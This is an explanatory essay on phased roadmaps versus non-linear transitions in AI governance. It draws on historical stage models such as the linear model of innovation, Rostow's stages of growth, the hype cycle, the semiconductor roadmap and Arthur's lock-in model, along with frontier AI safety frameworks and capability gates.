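# Phased roadmaps and non-linear transitions in the deployment and governance of advanced AI

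## What is a phased roadmap, and what does a non-linear model say instead?

A phased roadmap divides a transition into ordered phases, each with aims or conditions that must be met before the next begins. Governments and companies draw them up for energy systems, new medicines and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). In the usual AI roadmap, systems gain abilities level by level, companies release them in steps, and rules and safeguards tighten as the systems grow more powerful. Critics reply that large technical transitions seldom follow a set order, and that a plan that assumes one may leave people unprepared.

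*Capability* is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone outside its developer can use it. *Deployment* means putting a system to real use, including internal deployment, where a company's staff use a model that hasn't been released to the public. *Governance* covers the laws, standards and company policies people use to try to steer capability and deployment. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field.

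Neither of those last two has an agreed boundary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, lists eight definitions in current use. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A roadmap phase labelled "AGI" could refer to either milestone, although their median dates are 69 years apart.

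### The claims inside a stage model

A stage model goes further than a roadmap. It is a claim that a process goes through the same phases in the same order wherever it occurs, as a caterpillar becomes a pupa and then a butterfly. In *Explaining Development and Change in Organizations*, Van de Ven and Poole (1995) sorted about 20 theories of change from many disciplines into four basic types. Stage models belong to the type they call "life-cycle" theory. In its pure form, there is a single sequence in which each stage keeps what earlier stages gained and must come before the next.

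That is several claims in one package, and they can fail separately.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Fixed order: the phases come in one sequence | Cases in which a "later" phase regularly comes first |
| No skipping: every phase occurs | Cases that reach the end without one of the phases |
| Precondition: each phase makes the next one possible | A later phase that works just as well without the earlier one |
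| No return: a phase, once over, stays over | Cases that fall back or repeat a phase |
| One path for all: every case follows the same sequence | Groups of cases that each follow a different sequence |

The precondition claim is the strongest because it concerns causes. If each phase makes the next possible, nobody can skip a phase or reach a later one first. But the fact that one phase usually comes before another does not show that it makes the other possible. Most people learn to ride a bicycle before they learn to drive, yet someone who never cycled can still pass a driving test. A precondition also does not rule out a return to an earlier phase. A house needs foundations before walls, but it can still lose its walls.

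Many stage theorists defend only a weaker version. *The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) sets out seven stages, from never having heard of a health hazard to keeping up a protective habit. In this model, people usually pass through the stages in order, but they can slide back, and some move so fast that they effectively skip stages, like a patient who agrees to a new screening test as soon as a doctor suggests it. One of the seven stages, deciding not to act, is a side branch with no later stage after it. The weaker version is more believable than the strict one but harder to refute, since a single case of skipping or reversal no longer counts against it.

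OpenAI has already reversed one AI deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company later restored limited access with new monitoring. This sequence fits Weinstein and colleagues' kind of model easily, but it doesn't fit a strict stage model.

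### An order that people impose

Drug trials show that an order can exist without being natural. *Phases of an investigation*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, divides trials of a previously untested drug into what are generally three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to roughly 20 to 80 people to learn how the body processes it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase 2, they test whether the drug works in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, and look for its common short-term risks. Phase 3 usually includes several hundred to several thousand people and provides the further evidence that regulators and doctors need to weigh benefit against risk.

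Drug trials follow this sequence because a regulation requires it. A drug that cures a disease would still cure it if its maker skipped straight to five thousand patients. The rule has good reasons behind it, because few people take the drug while its dangers are unknown, and Phase 1 results help researchers design a valid Phase 2. The order is still loose, since the phases "may overlap" under the regulation. Van de Ven and Poole use drug approval as their example of a sequence that an institution prescribes, as distinct from one that rests on logic or nature, such as a child learning to handle objects before learning to write.

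If every drug on the market went through the three phases in order, that track record would be evidence of the regulator's power, not of how drugs would develop without regulation. The same is true of an AI company's track record if it releases models in steps because its own policy requires it.

### Where one phase ends

Planners mark the end of a phase in three main ways: by a date, by a capability level or by a body of evidence.

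A fixed date is the simplest way to mark the start of a phase. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, specifies when its duties take effect. Companies can prepare for the date, but it arrives even if regulators are not ready or the technology has changed.

Frontier safety frameworks state which capability levels call for which safeguards. Because the safeguards depend on capability rather than dates, the frameworks can in principle work at any speed of progress. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development. In practice, someone has to measure the level, and the answer may remain unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models "may have"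 a critical level of cyber capability, and it treated that possibility as enough to require its strictest security safeguards for work on them.

When the boundary between phases is a body of evidence, whoever wants to proceed must supply it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to "establish more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model acts as its developers intend. Safety-critical industries formalize this kind of boundary as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Someone must still judge how much evidence is enough, and that person often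 wants the project to proceed.

Any of these boundaries can serve as a *gate*, a condition that must hold before a project may enter its next phase. A *trigger* is an observed event or measurement that sets off an action agreed in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners who expect AGI to be far off should revise their assumptions if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. If no one takes the required measurement, a gate keeps the project in its current phase, while a trigger fails to set off the agreed action.

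### Four ways a transition can be non-linear

A non-linear transition is a change whose course depends on feedback, thresholds or earlier events, so it may skip, repeat, reverse or merge phases. Four mechanisms can cause this, alone or together.

*Feedback* occurs when the results of a process affect its causes. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI systems do part of the work of AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems take on more of the work. Under a wide range of assumptions in his model, the period between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that can fully replace human researchers may last a few years rather than decades. Accelerating progress driven by AI systems that improve AI systems is called an *intelligence explosion*. It could cause phases that a roadmap treats as separate to overlap.

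A *threshold* is a level beyond which a small further change produces a large or self-sustaining one. In an epidemic, if each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, one case leads to about ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the outbreak dies out. If each infects 1.1 others, the expected number of cases keeps growing until the disease begins to run out of people to infect. Crossing back over a threshold does not always undo the change, and this failure to return is called *hysteresis*. For example, a shop that closes in a recession may stay closed after its customers' incomes recover.

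*Path dependence* means that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. Suppose the first few people to cross a field walk around a puddle and wear down the grass. Later walkers follow their track, and the bend remains after the puddle has dried. Two identical fields can therefore end up with different paths, which counts against any claim that every case follows the same course. Economists use the term *lock-in* when a state becomes too costly to leave, even for an alternative that would have been better at the start.

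The last mechanism is that steps may run in parallel or not happen at all. Drug trial phases can overlap, for example, and many households in poorer countries bought a mobile phone without having had a landline.

### Why fast growth is a different matter

People often call AI progress "non-linear" when they mean it is exponential. Exponential growth alone does not refute a stage model, because any curve that only rises passes its milestones in order, however steep it is. Suppose the length of task an AI system can finish doubles every six months. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or 18 months, and going from eight hours to 64 takes another 18. In general, if capability starts at C₀ and doubles every *d* months, it reaches level L after *d* × log₂(L/C₀) months, so it always reaches a higher level later.

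Milestones arrive in order even when growth is faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 60 months (6 ÷ 0.1). Real systems would hit some limit before then. Up to that limit, the milestones would stay in order but come closer together, and a gate that needs six months of testing is of little use between two phases six weeks apart.

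A plan can fail because events move faster than expected, even if they happen in the expected order. Sarma and colleagues mention the small example of the International AI Safety Report. It was published in January 2025 on an annual cycle, but needed two interim updates that autumn because capabilities were advancing too fast for a yearly report.

The argument also depends on measuring AI ability on a single scale. Writing software and folding laundry are different abilities, and if they improve at different rates, one can overtake the other. Which reaches human level first is then an empirical question that a growth rate for "AI" as a whole can't answer.

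### Describing and guiding

The International Energy Agency's planning guide *Energy Technology Roadmaps* (2014) defines a roadmap as a strategic plan of the steps an organisation needs to take to reach stated goals. Its main purpose is to guide action rather than to predict. According to the guide, writing a roadmap often matters as much as the document itself, because it aligns people in a common course of action, sometimes for the first time. The guide also recommends that planners revise the roadmap, typically every two to five years.

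A roadmap can be a useful guide even if its predictions are wrong. For example, electric carmakers and charging firms each hesitate to build before the other does. A published plan can get both to start in the same year, even if every later date in it turns out to be mistaken. Some AI roadmaps are explicitly offered only as guides. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until that year, is labelled "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Van de Ven and Poole's terms, such plans fit goal-driven change, in which people set an aim, act, evaluate and adjust, without a set sequence of stages.

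A forecast can also be accurate without helping anyone decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason officials have underused forecasts. A decision-maker who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

The two uses need different evidence. To support a stage model as a description, researchers should define the phases before they look at the cases. Otherwise, as Van de Ven and Poole warn, they can too easily find however many stages they expect in a complex process. Showing that people in different stages differ also isn't enough, since gradual change produces such differences too.

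Weinstein and colleagues recommend a better test and describe an example from Columbus, Ohio, a city with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The study followed 1,897 homeowners, some undecided about testing their homes and others who had decided to test but had not yet done so. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive a video about the local danger, a video about how easy testing is (with an order form), both, or neither. If the stages are real, the two groups should need different kinds of encouragement. Among those who had already decided to test, 32.5 percent of those sent the "easy" video ordered a test, compared with 10.4 percent of those sent the "danger" video and 8.0 percent of the control group. Among the undecided, 41.7 percent of those sent the danger video moved forward at least one stage, compared with 18.8 percent of controls, but hardly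 any of them ordered a test.

That is decent evidence for two distinct stages, though the results don't fully fit the theory. The easy video alone also moved 36.4 percent of the undecided forward, and their test orders rose from 5.1 to 10.1 percent, where the model predicted no change. Weinstein and colleagues report that difference as statistically insignificant, but the groups had only about 130 to 140 people each. The experiment also did not test the earliest stages.

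Nobody can run such an experiment on the arrival of advanced AI. There is only one history to observe, and the few leading companies watch and copy each other, so if they go through stages in the same order, imitation could be the reason. Researchers can still write down the order they expect in advance and see whether it holds. Repeated skips, reversals or early arrivals would count against it.

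A roadmap meant as a guide can be judged by what people did with it. *Technology roadmaps*, a study of four renewable energy roadmaps, judged success by whether the target organisation had translated a roadmap's objectives into actions or policies. The IEA guide also requires the plan to achieve its intended outcome. This extra condition is needed because people can faithfully follow a bad plan, and a roadmap based on poor analysis may coordinate them very well around the wrong technology. *Technology roadmaps for transition management* (McDowall, 2012) studied roadmaps for hydrogen energy and concluded that such roadmaps need sounder and more transparent analysis and participation.

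The strongest evidence that a roadmap works as a guide would be a gate that stopped something that would otherwise have gone ahead, or a better result than similar projects achieved without a plan. Gates that leaders waive under pressure and objectives that no one acts on count against it. A missed date counts against the roadmap as a description, but whether it also counts against the roadmap as a guide depends on why the date slipped and what people did with the extra time.

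## How did earlier stage models fare against the evidence?

Researchers have had decades to check older stage models of technology, economic growth and democratization against what happened. Few of the models have held up as claims about a fixed order, though they failed at different points. One long dispute about where inventions come from depended largely on how researchers counted.

### The linear model of innovation

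According to the linear model, innovation starts with basic research (work done to understand something, with no particular use in mind), moves on to applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. A government that accepts this model will fund basic science and expect products to follow.

Nobody has settled where the linear model came from. Many writers credit Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, whose 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* urged the US government to keep funding basic research after the war. Bush called such research "the pacemaker of technological progress", but Backhouse and Maas note that historians have debated whether his report affirmed the linear model. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, concluded that no one had documented the model's source. He thinks several groups built it step by step, and that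 official statistics, which sort spending into basic research, applied research and development, helped it persist. Elsewhere, Godin gives a leading role to the MIT economist W. Rupert Maclaurin, who in the 1940s and 1950s analysed innovation as a series of steps.

The historian David Edgerton went further in a 2004 essay, *"The linear model" did not exist*, where he argued that academics had largely created the model in order to criticise it. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, he writes that no academic "would be seen dead" advocating it, although he thinks popular histories still assume it.

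The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, did make the precondition claim, though, and its budget depended on that claim. Works in Progress' *innovation is not linear* quotes the NSF's second annual report, in which officials described a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development where "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding".

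In many cases, industry or technology led academic science, the reverse of the order in the linear model. Industrial firms pioneered the scientific study of photography, metallurgy and semiconductors, and universities followed, according to Edgerton (2008). Klein (2015), in *More on the Linear Model of Science and Technology*, relays economic historian Joel Mokyr's summary of Nathan Rosenberg's work, which showed that technology gives science its instruments and much of its agenda. Engineers sometimes did things that scientists had declared impossible. In 1991 Rosenberg wrote, "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3873*, 2022).

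Kline and Rosenberg had already proposed a replacement, the chain-linked model, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). Its central chain starts with a potential market, then runs through invention or first design, detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and distribution. Research and the stock of existing knowledge run alongside the whole chain, rather than research being its first link. Engineers turn to new research only when they can't solve a problem with existing knowledge. Feedback loops join each step to the one before, and complaints from users can send a product back to any earlier step.

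Suppose a new pump leaks in hot weather. The maker might adjust the assembly line or redesign the seal. If no known rubber survives the heat, the maker might pay for research into rubber, and that research would come after the product. Kline and Rosenberg's model also kept a direct route from science to invention, which they thought rare but important, as with semiconductors and lasers.

The chain-linked model fits far more cases than the linear one. For example, *Innovation* (2010), a historical case study of engine design, found that knowledge moved back and forth between different groups and settings. But the chain-linked model has loops between nearly every pair of steps, so it is compatible with nearly any sequence and offers few predictions that could fail.

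### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two US agencies tried to test stage models with quantitative studies. The Department of Defense had teams of scientists and engineers examine 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including missiles, a howitzer, sea mines and a cargo plane. The teams compared the equipment with earlier systems that did roughly the same job, then traced what was new back to individual "events", each a novel idea and the work that first tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, lists 710 events.

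Sherwin and Isenson, who oversaw the project, summarised it in the journal *Science* in 1967. They classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Only 0.3 percent, about two of the 710 events, counted as undirected science, meaning research with no application in view. In over 85 percent of the technology events, a group working on applications had defined the problem beforehand.

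The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its researchers traced five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a method of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid). About 70 percent of the events they found were "non-mission" research, which they defined as work motivated by the search for knowledge without special regard for its use.

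| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| How far back | To the end of the Second World War | As far as the 1850s |
| Where the count stops | After development of the system has begun | When the innovation first appears |
| Undirected research as a share of events | 0.3 percent | About 70 percent |

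The length of the look-back explains part of the gap. Defense Department data showed that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. For the Bullpup missile, whose development began in 1954, the count excluded any research done more than nine years earlier. In TRACES, non-mission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, a period that a short look-back would miss.

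Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 are non-mission research. About 70 percent of those happened more than 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit leaves 21. The same limit removes about 38 percent of mission-oriented events. If the other 30 events all followed that pattern, about 19 would remain, and the non-mission share would fall from 70 percent to about 53 percent. If all 30 remained, it would fall to 41 percent. By this rough calculation, the shorter look-back lowers the non-mission share considerably, but leaves it far above 0.3 percent.

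The rest of the gap comes from what each team chose to count. Hindsight counted only advances that a new weapon used and its predecessor did not, so it excluded Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which both generations relied on. Hindsight also studied improvements to existing kinds of equipment, while TRACES picked new inventions. The TRACES teams sorted events with looser definitions and stopped counting when the innovation appeared, which left out much of the later engineering.

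Each agency also got the answer that favoured its own budget. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the NSF of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Defense Department's results. Defenders of Hindsight add that its events had already become rare well before its look-back reached 20 years, which suggests that a longer one would have added few. But if undirected research tends to come in an earlier wave, a longer look-back could still have found that wave beyond the quiet period.

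Isenson still saw a role for basic science, writing in the final report that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Counting events also gives the transistor the same weight as an improved bracket. Neither count can show whether an invention would have been possible without a particular piece of earlier science, which is what testing the linear model's precondition claim requires. TRACES even found feedback of the kind Kline and Rosenberg later described, in which development work sometimes prompted new non-mission research that proved crucial to the final product.

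Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo's *In defence of the linear model* (2010) accepts some of the criticisms but argues that many others rest on loose readings of the model and unwarranted assumptions. The paper has a point. Evidence that research often follows invention refutes the claim that every innovation starts in basic science, but not the narrower claim that some innovations depend on earlier science and that a country that stops funding such science may eventually run short of them.

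Hindsight also had a less noticed finding about gates. For at least three systems, the Bullpup, the C-141 cargo plane and the Lance missile, development began only after assurances that the necessary science and technology were in hand. The assurances were wrong. About 41 percent of the Lance events took place after development had started. Isenson's explanation was that designers judge a new system by extrapolating from experience, and they have to extrapolate further for more advanced systems. The Mark 56 and 57 sea mines went better. Their developers went through an extra phase of advanced development, and production began only after they had demonstrated a prototype, which is more reliable evidence than an engineer's assurance.

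### Rostow's stages of growth

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the economist W. W. Rostow claimed that countries develop through five stages in a fixed order: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity and the age of high mass consumption. He treated take-off as a threshold after which growth would sustain itself. He expected it to last two or three decades, during which productive investment would rise from about 5 percent of national income to more than 10 percent.

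Simon Kuznets, an economist who had assembled much of the historical data on national income, tested Rostow's idea of a take-off in *Notes on the Take-off* (1963). He found little sign of the predicted jump in investment during the decades Rostow had named. He also objected that the stages overlapped. If the preconditions and the take-off share most of their features, a historian can't tell from the data which stage a country is in.

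Alexander Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) attacked the idea of fixed preconditions, arguing that countries without them could find substitutes. Britain, Germany and Russia all needed capital, but only Britain, which industrialised first, had the supposed precondition of private wealth built up over a long period, which its factory owners could draw on. Germany had less of it, so large banks gathered savings and lent them to industry. In Russia, where even the banks were weak, the state raised the money through taxes and directed it into railways and heavy industry.

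Latecomers could do this partly because another country had industrialised first. A German bank in the 1870s could lend to a steelworks whose methods had already made money elsewhere, which was much safer than backing the first British ironmasters had been. Britain's industrialisation changed the route for every country after it (a case of path dependence), so countries were never likely to all follow the same path.

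Gerschenkron still thought industrialisation followed a pattern. He expected more backward countries to industrialise in faster spurts, with larger plants and a bigger role for banks or the state. One weakness of his idea is that a historian who finds a precondition missing can nearly always find something to call its substitute. To make the claim testable, the historian has to specify in advance what function the substitute must perform, such as raising capital, and predict that a country without one will fail to industrialise.

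### Nolan's stages of computing

In 1973, Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School proposed that organisations go through four stages in their use of computers. He drew the idea from the computing budgets of three firms, where spending seemed to follow an S-shaped curve. By 1979 he had six stages:

1. *Initiation*: the organisation installs its first computers, usually for accounting.
2. *Contagion*: uses spread quickly, with little control over cost.
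3. *Control*: managers react with budgets and formal procedures.
4. *Integration*: staff rebuild separate programs so that they work together.
5. *Data administration*: the organisation manages its data as a shared resource.
6. *Maturity*: its systems match the way the organisation works.

Nolan's model spread quickly among managers and consultants, who used it to work out where a company stood and what to do next. It was easier to test than Rostow's because it had several markers for each stage, including the organisation's mix of applications, its planning methods and its users' awareness. If the stages are real, those markers should advance together, so a company with stage-four planning should not have stage-two applications.

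Drury tested the stage model in *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth* (1983), using survey data on organisations' data-processing departments, and found that the markers of each stage did not line up well enough to support the model as a whole. *A Critique of the Stage Hypothesis* (Benbasat, Dexter and colleagues, 1984) reviewed the available empirical studies and found that most of the evidence went against the model. Much of that evidence came from surveys at a single point in time, which researchers can use to check whether the markers match but not to follow one organisation from stage to stage.

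King and Kraemer (1984) suggested a reason in *Evolution and Organizational Information Systems*. They argued that Nolan had described a path towards a known end without explaining what moves an organisation along it. He assumed organisations were heading for maturity, but the technology kept changing, so there was no fixed state to mature into. In the early 1980s, a company that had just brought its central mainframe under control soon had staff buying personal computers, and Nolan's contagion stage began again.

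### Countries in transition to democracy

Thomas Carothers, who studied aid programmes that promote democracy, found a similar stage model in US foreign policy. Officials planned aid around three stages they expected a country leaving dictatorship to pass through: an *opening*, when the regime begins to weaken; a *breakthrough*, when it falls and a new government takes power through elections; and *consolidation*, when democratic habits and institutions become established.

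In *The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002), Carothers counted how many countries had followed the sequence. He judged that probably fewer than 20 of the nearly 100 countries that policymakers regarded as in transition were clearly on their way to becoming well-functioning democracies. A few had returned to open dictatorship. Most had settled into a "gray zone" between dictatorship and democracy. Some of those had real elections and changes of government, but also corrupt elites and little public participation beyond voting. In others, one party or family dominated politics while leaving some room for opposition. Carothers thought that many of these countries were not in transition to anything, and that calling them "transitional" hid this from the people who designed the aid.

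His count is one expert's judgement at one date, and there is no agreed test for being "on the way". Guillermo O'Donnell, a leading scholar of transitions, replied in the same journal that he and his colleagues had never claimed that the fall of a dictatorship must lead to democracy. As with the linear model, scholars had been more careful than the officials, who spent money based on a simplified version.

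Not all the successes lasted. Carothers put Hungary among the clearest cases of progress, but in 2019 Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, downgraded it from "Free" to "Partly Free".

### The hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research company Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. It describes how expectations of a new technology change. They climb to a peak after a breakthrough attracts attention, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. The technology then reaches a plateau of ordinary use.

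Most technologies don't follow the course the hype cycle describes. In 2024, *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many came into wide use without the dramatic rise and fall. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never came out. Michael Mullany reached a similar result in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), a review of Gartner's own annual charts. He found that few technologies moved through the phases in an identifiable way, and that the charts had missed most of the period's important technologies when they were new.

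An investor who believes in the cycle will hold on to a failing technology, because in the model a recovery follows the trough. Going by *The Economist*'s six-in-ten estimate, that investor would lose more often than not.

Even a technology that fits the curve may not be maturing. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can produce the whole pattern of rise, fall and recovery in expectations. People copy each other's enthusiasm and then each other's doubts, whether or not the technology is improving.

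### Looking for order in the events themselves

All of these tests start from a list of stages and check whether cases fit it. In *Learning the Innovation Journey* (1996), Cheng and Van de Ven instead recorded events first and looked for patterns afterwards. They used records of two medical innovations from beginning to end. One was a cochlear implant, which lets deaf people perceive sound by stimulating the hearing nerve, and the other was a machine that removes harmful components from a patient's blood. They coded each event by whether the team continued or changed its course of action and whether the outcome was good or bad, then turned the codes into a time series.

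Cheng and Van de Ven ran statistical tests on each series to determine whether its pattern was random, periodic or chaotic. In the technical sense, a chaotic process follows rules, but tiny differences at the start grow so quickly that nobody can predict its course for long. In both projects, actions and outcomes were chaotic in the early period and settled into a regular pattern later. The researchers interpreted this as a change in how the teams learned, from discovering what they might do to testing a course they had chosen.

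Two projects are a small sample, and tests for chaos work best on much longer data series than a few years of development provides. The result is still useful to planners because it suggests that a phased plan may fit the second half of a project much better than the first. Drug trials, for example, start only after someone has chosen a drug, when much of the disorderly work is over.

Sood and Tellis (2005) studied performance over much longer periods in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*. Managers often assume that a technology improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. This is also a stage model, in which a flattening curve signals that the last stage has begun. Sood and Tellis collected data on 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, printers, display monitors and data transfer. They compared rival technologies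 on a common measure, such as print resolution for dot-matrix, inkjet, laser and thermal printing.

Performance typically stayed flat for years, jumped, and went flat again, in steps of irregular length and height, rather than following a single S-curve. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never crossed, whereas in the standard account a new technology overtakes the old one once and permanently. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit, and a company that drops a technology at the first plateau may do so just before the next jump.

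Some of the steps may reflect how the researchers measured progress. They tracked products on the market, and a laboratory can improve steadily for years while its company releases new models only occasionally. Customers and competitors still face a real jump, whatever its cause.

### The semiconductor roadmap

The best case for roadmaps as guides comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. No chipmaker could keep up that pace alone. Each new generation of chips needed better machines for printing circuit patterns, better light-sensitive chemicals, purer materials and new test equipment. Different suppliers made these, and each needed years to develop the next version. If the printing machines arrived two years late, the other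 suppliers' investments would sit idle.

The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised a national roadmap in 1992 to deal with this problem. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and it became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Engineers from chipmakers, suppliers and universities met in working groups and wrote tables covering about the next 15 years. For each future generation of chips, they set a date, the size of the smallest features and what every step of manufacturing would have to achieve by then.

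The tables used colour to show whether anyone knew how to meet each requirement. Red meant that no one did, and engineers called a solid block of red the "red brick wall". Suppliers and research funders could see where the industry would get stuck and roughly when. The tables specified what a solution had to do and listed candidates, but left companies free to compete over which one to use.

The tables' forecasts were often wrong. The 1994 edition put chips with 0.18-micrometre features in 2001 and 0.13-micrometre features in 2004. The industry reached those sizes in about 1999 and 2001, partly because a public timetable gave every company a date to beat. Early international editions listed printing with extreme ultraviolet light as a candidate for the 2000s, but chipmakers did not use it in volume production until about 2019. In the meantime, they used older machines to expose a single layer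 of the chip more than once. The roadmap remained usable despite that delay because it set requirements for each generation without committing the industry to one way of meeting them.

It is hard to say how much of the progress the roadmap caused. Chips had been improving at a similar pace for more than 25 years before the first edition, and there was no second chip industry without a roadmap for comparison. The better evidence that the roadmap mattered is that competing companies kept lending engineers to write it for more than two decades, and suppliers timed their development work by it.

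The semiconductor roadmap ended when the conditions that made it useful no longer held. It depended on a single goal, smaller transistors, that served nearly every customer. From the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors no longer made chips much faster, because the chips ran too hot. Customers' needs also differed: phone makers wanted low power consumption and built-in sensors, while data centres had other requirements. Fewer companies had a stake in a common plan, too. Rachel Courtland reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2016 that 19 companies had made leading-edge logic chips in 2001 and only four still did: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. Four large chipmakers can tell their suppliers directly what they need, and they have good reason to hide their plans from each other.

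The final edition of the semiconductor roadmap came out in 2016. Its organisers moved to a successor under the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The new roadmap starts with what computer systems will need and works back to the chips. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the smallest transistors, which reduced the number of companies competing to do so from four to three.

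## How do path dependence and thresholds change the course of a transition?

Chipmakers could plan together because they had already settled on silicon transistors. Many transitions begin with several technologies competing for the same job, and the winner may depend on which ones the first adopters happen to choose. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how small accidents can decide such a contest in a 1983 working paper and then in a 1989 article. Other works have cited the 1989 article more than 13,000 times, by Page's count in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

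### A market that tips

Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) models two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, pick whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience or its users can share parts, files or skills. Economists call this *increasing returns* to adoption.

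Suppose the values are as follows:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R user | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier A user | 8 + 0.5 for each earlier B user |
| Type S user | 8 + 0.5 for each earlier A user | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier B user |

The first S user to arrive in an empty market picks B, which is worth 10 to them, over A, which is worth 8. Under the rule in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, later S users pick A once its lead exceeds the gap between these starting values divided by the value each adopter adds, which is (10 − 8) ÷ 0.5 = 4. At a lead of exactly 4, A and B are worth the same to an S user, who can be assumed to pick B. At a lead of 5, everyone picks A, so each new user widens the lead and B never gains another. The same happens in reverse if B gets 5 ahead.

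Until one technology leads by five users, all users follow their own taste, so the lead is a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal chance. Starting from zero, the lead takes an average of 5 × 5 = 25 adoptions to reach five in either direction, and each technology wins half the time. One time in 16, the first five users are all of the same type and the market tips at once. If A is ahead by *x* users, it wins with probability (5 + *x*)/10, so a head start of two users gives it a 70 percent chance.

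An observer who knew every user's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could only guess which technology would win. In a market with diminishing returns, the order hardly matters. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first. If each adopter *subtracted* 0.5 from a technology's value, users would switch to whichever technology was behind, the lead would never exceed 5, and the market would split about evenly.

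In the example, A and B are equally good, so nothing is lost whichever wins. That changes if each B user adds 1 instead of 0.5. If the first five users happen to be type R, they all take A, and the next S user does too, since A is now worth 10.5 to them and B is worth 10. After 100 users, A is worth 60 to the next R user. If all 100 had chosen B, B would have been worth 108 to that same user. The users end up with the worse option even though each of them picked the better one available at the time.

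These results depend on Arthur's assumptions that users do not look ahead, nobody owns either technology, and the benefits of adoption keep growing. A company that owned B could sell it at a loss until it caught up with A. If the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies can survive. If users do look ahead, lock-in can happen faster, because people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it before it is ahead.

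### Going back costs more

Arthur's model also produces hysteresis. If A leads by 40 users, that lead adds 20 to its value relative to B, so an S user, who originally preferred B by 2, now prefers A by 18. B must improve by more than 18 to win back S users, and by more than 22 to win everyone. In an empty market, an improvement of just over 2 would have won everyone.

Even an improvement of 19 in B would probably fail to win it the market. S users would return to B while R users stayed with A, and A's lead would start to wander again from 40. If the lead rose to 43, everyone would choose A, but it would have to fall to 33 before everyone chose B. B's chance of taking the market would be 3 in 10.

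A government that wanted A to win could, from the start, pay each arriving user just enough to choose it, whatever their type. It would pay slightly more than 2 to the first user and 0.5 less to each user after that, reaching almost nothing for the fifth, for a total of about 5. It could then stop paying, and A would keep the market. If A already led by 40 users, the government would have to pay 45 users in a row to move the market to B, starting at just over 22, for a total of about 495.

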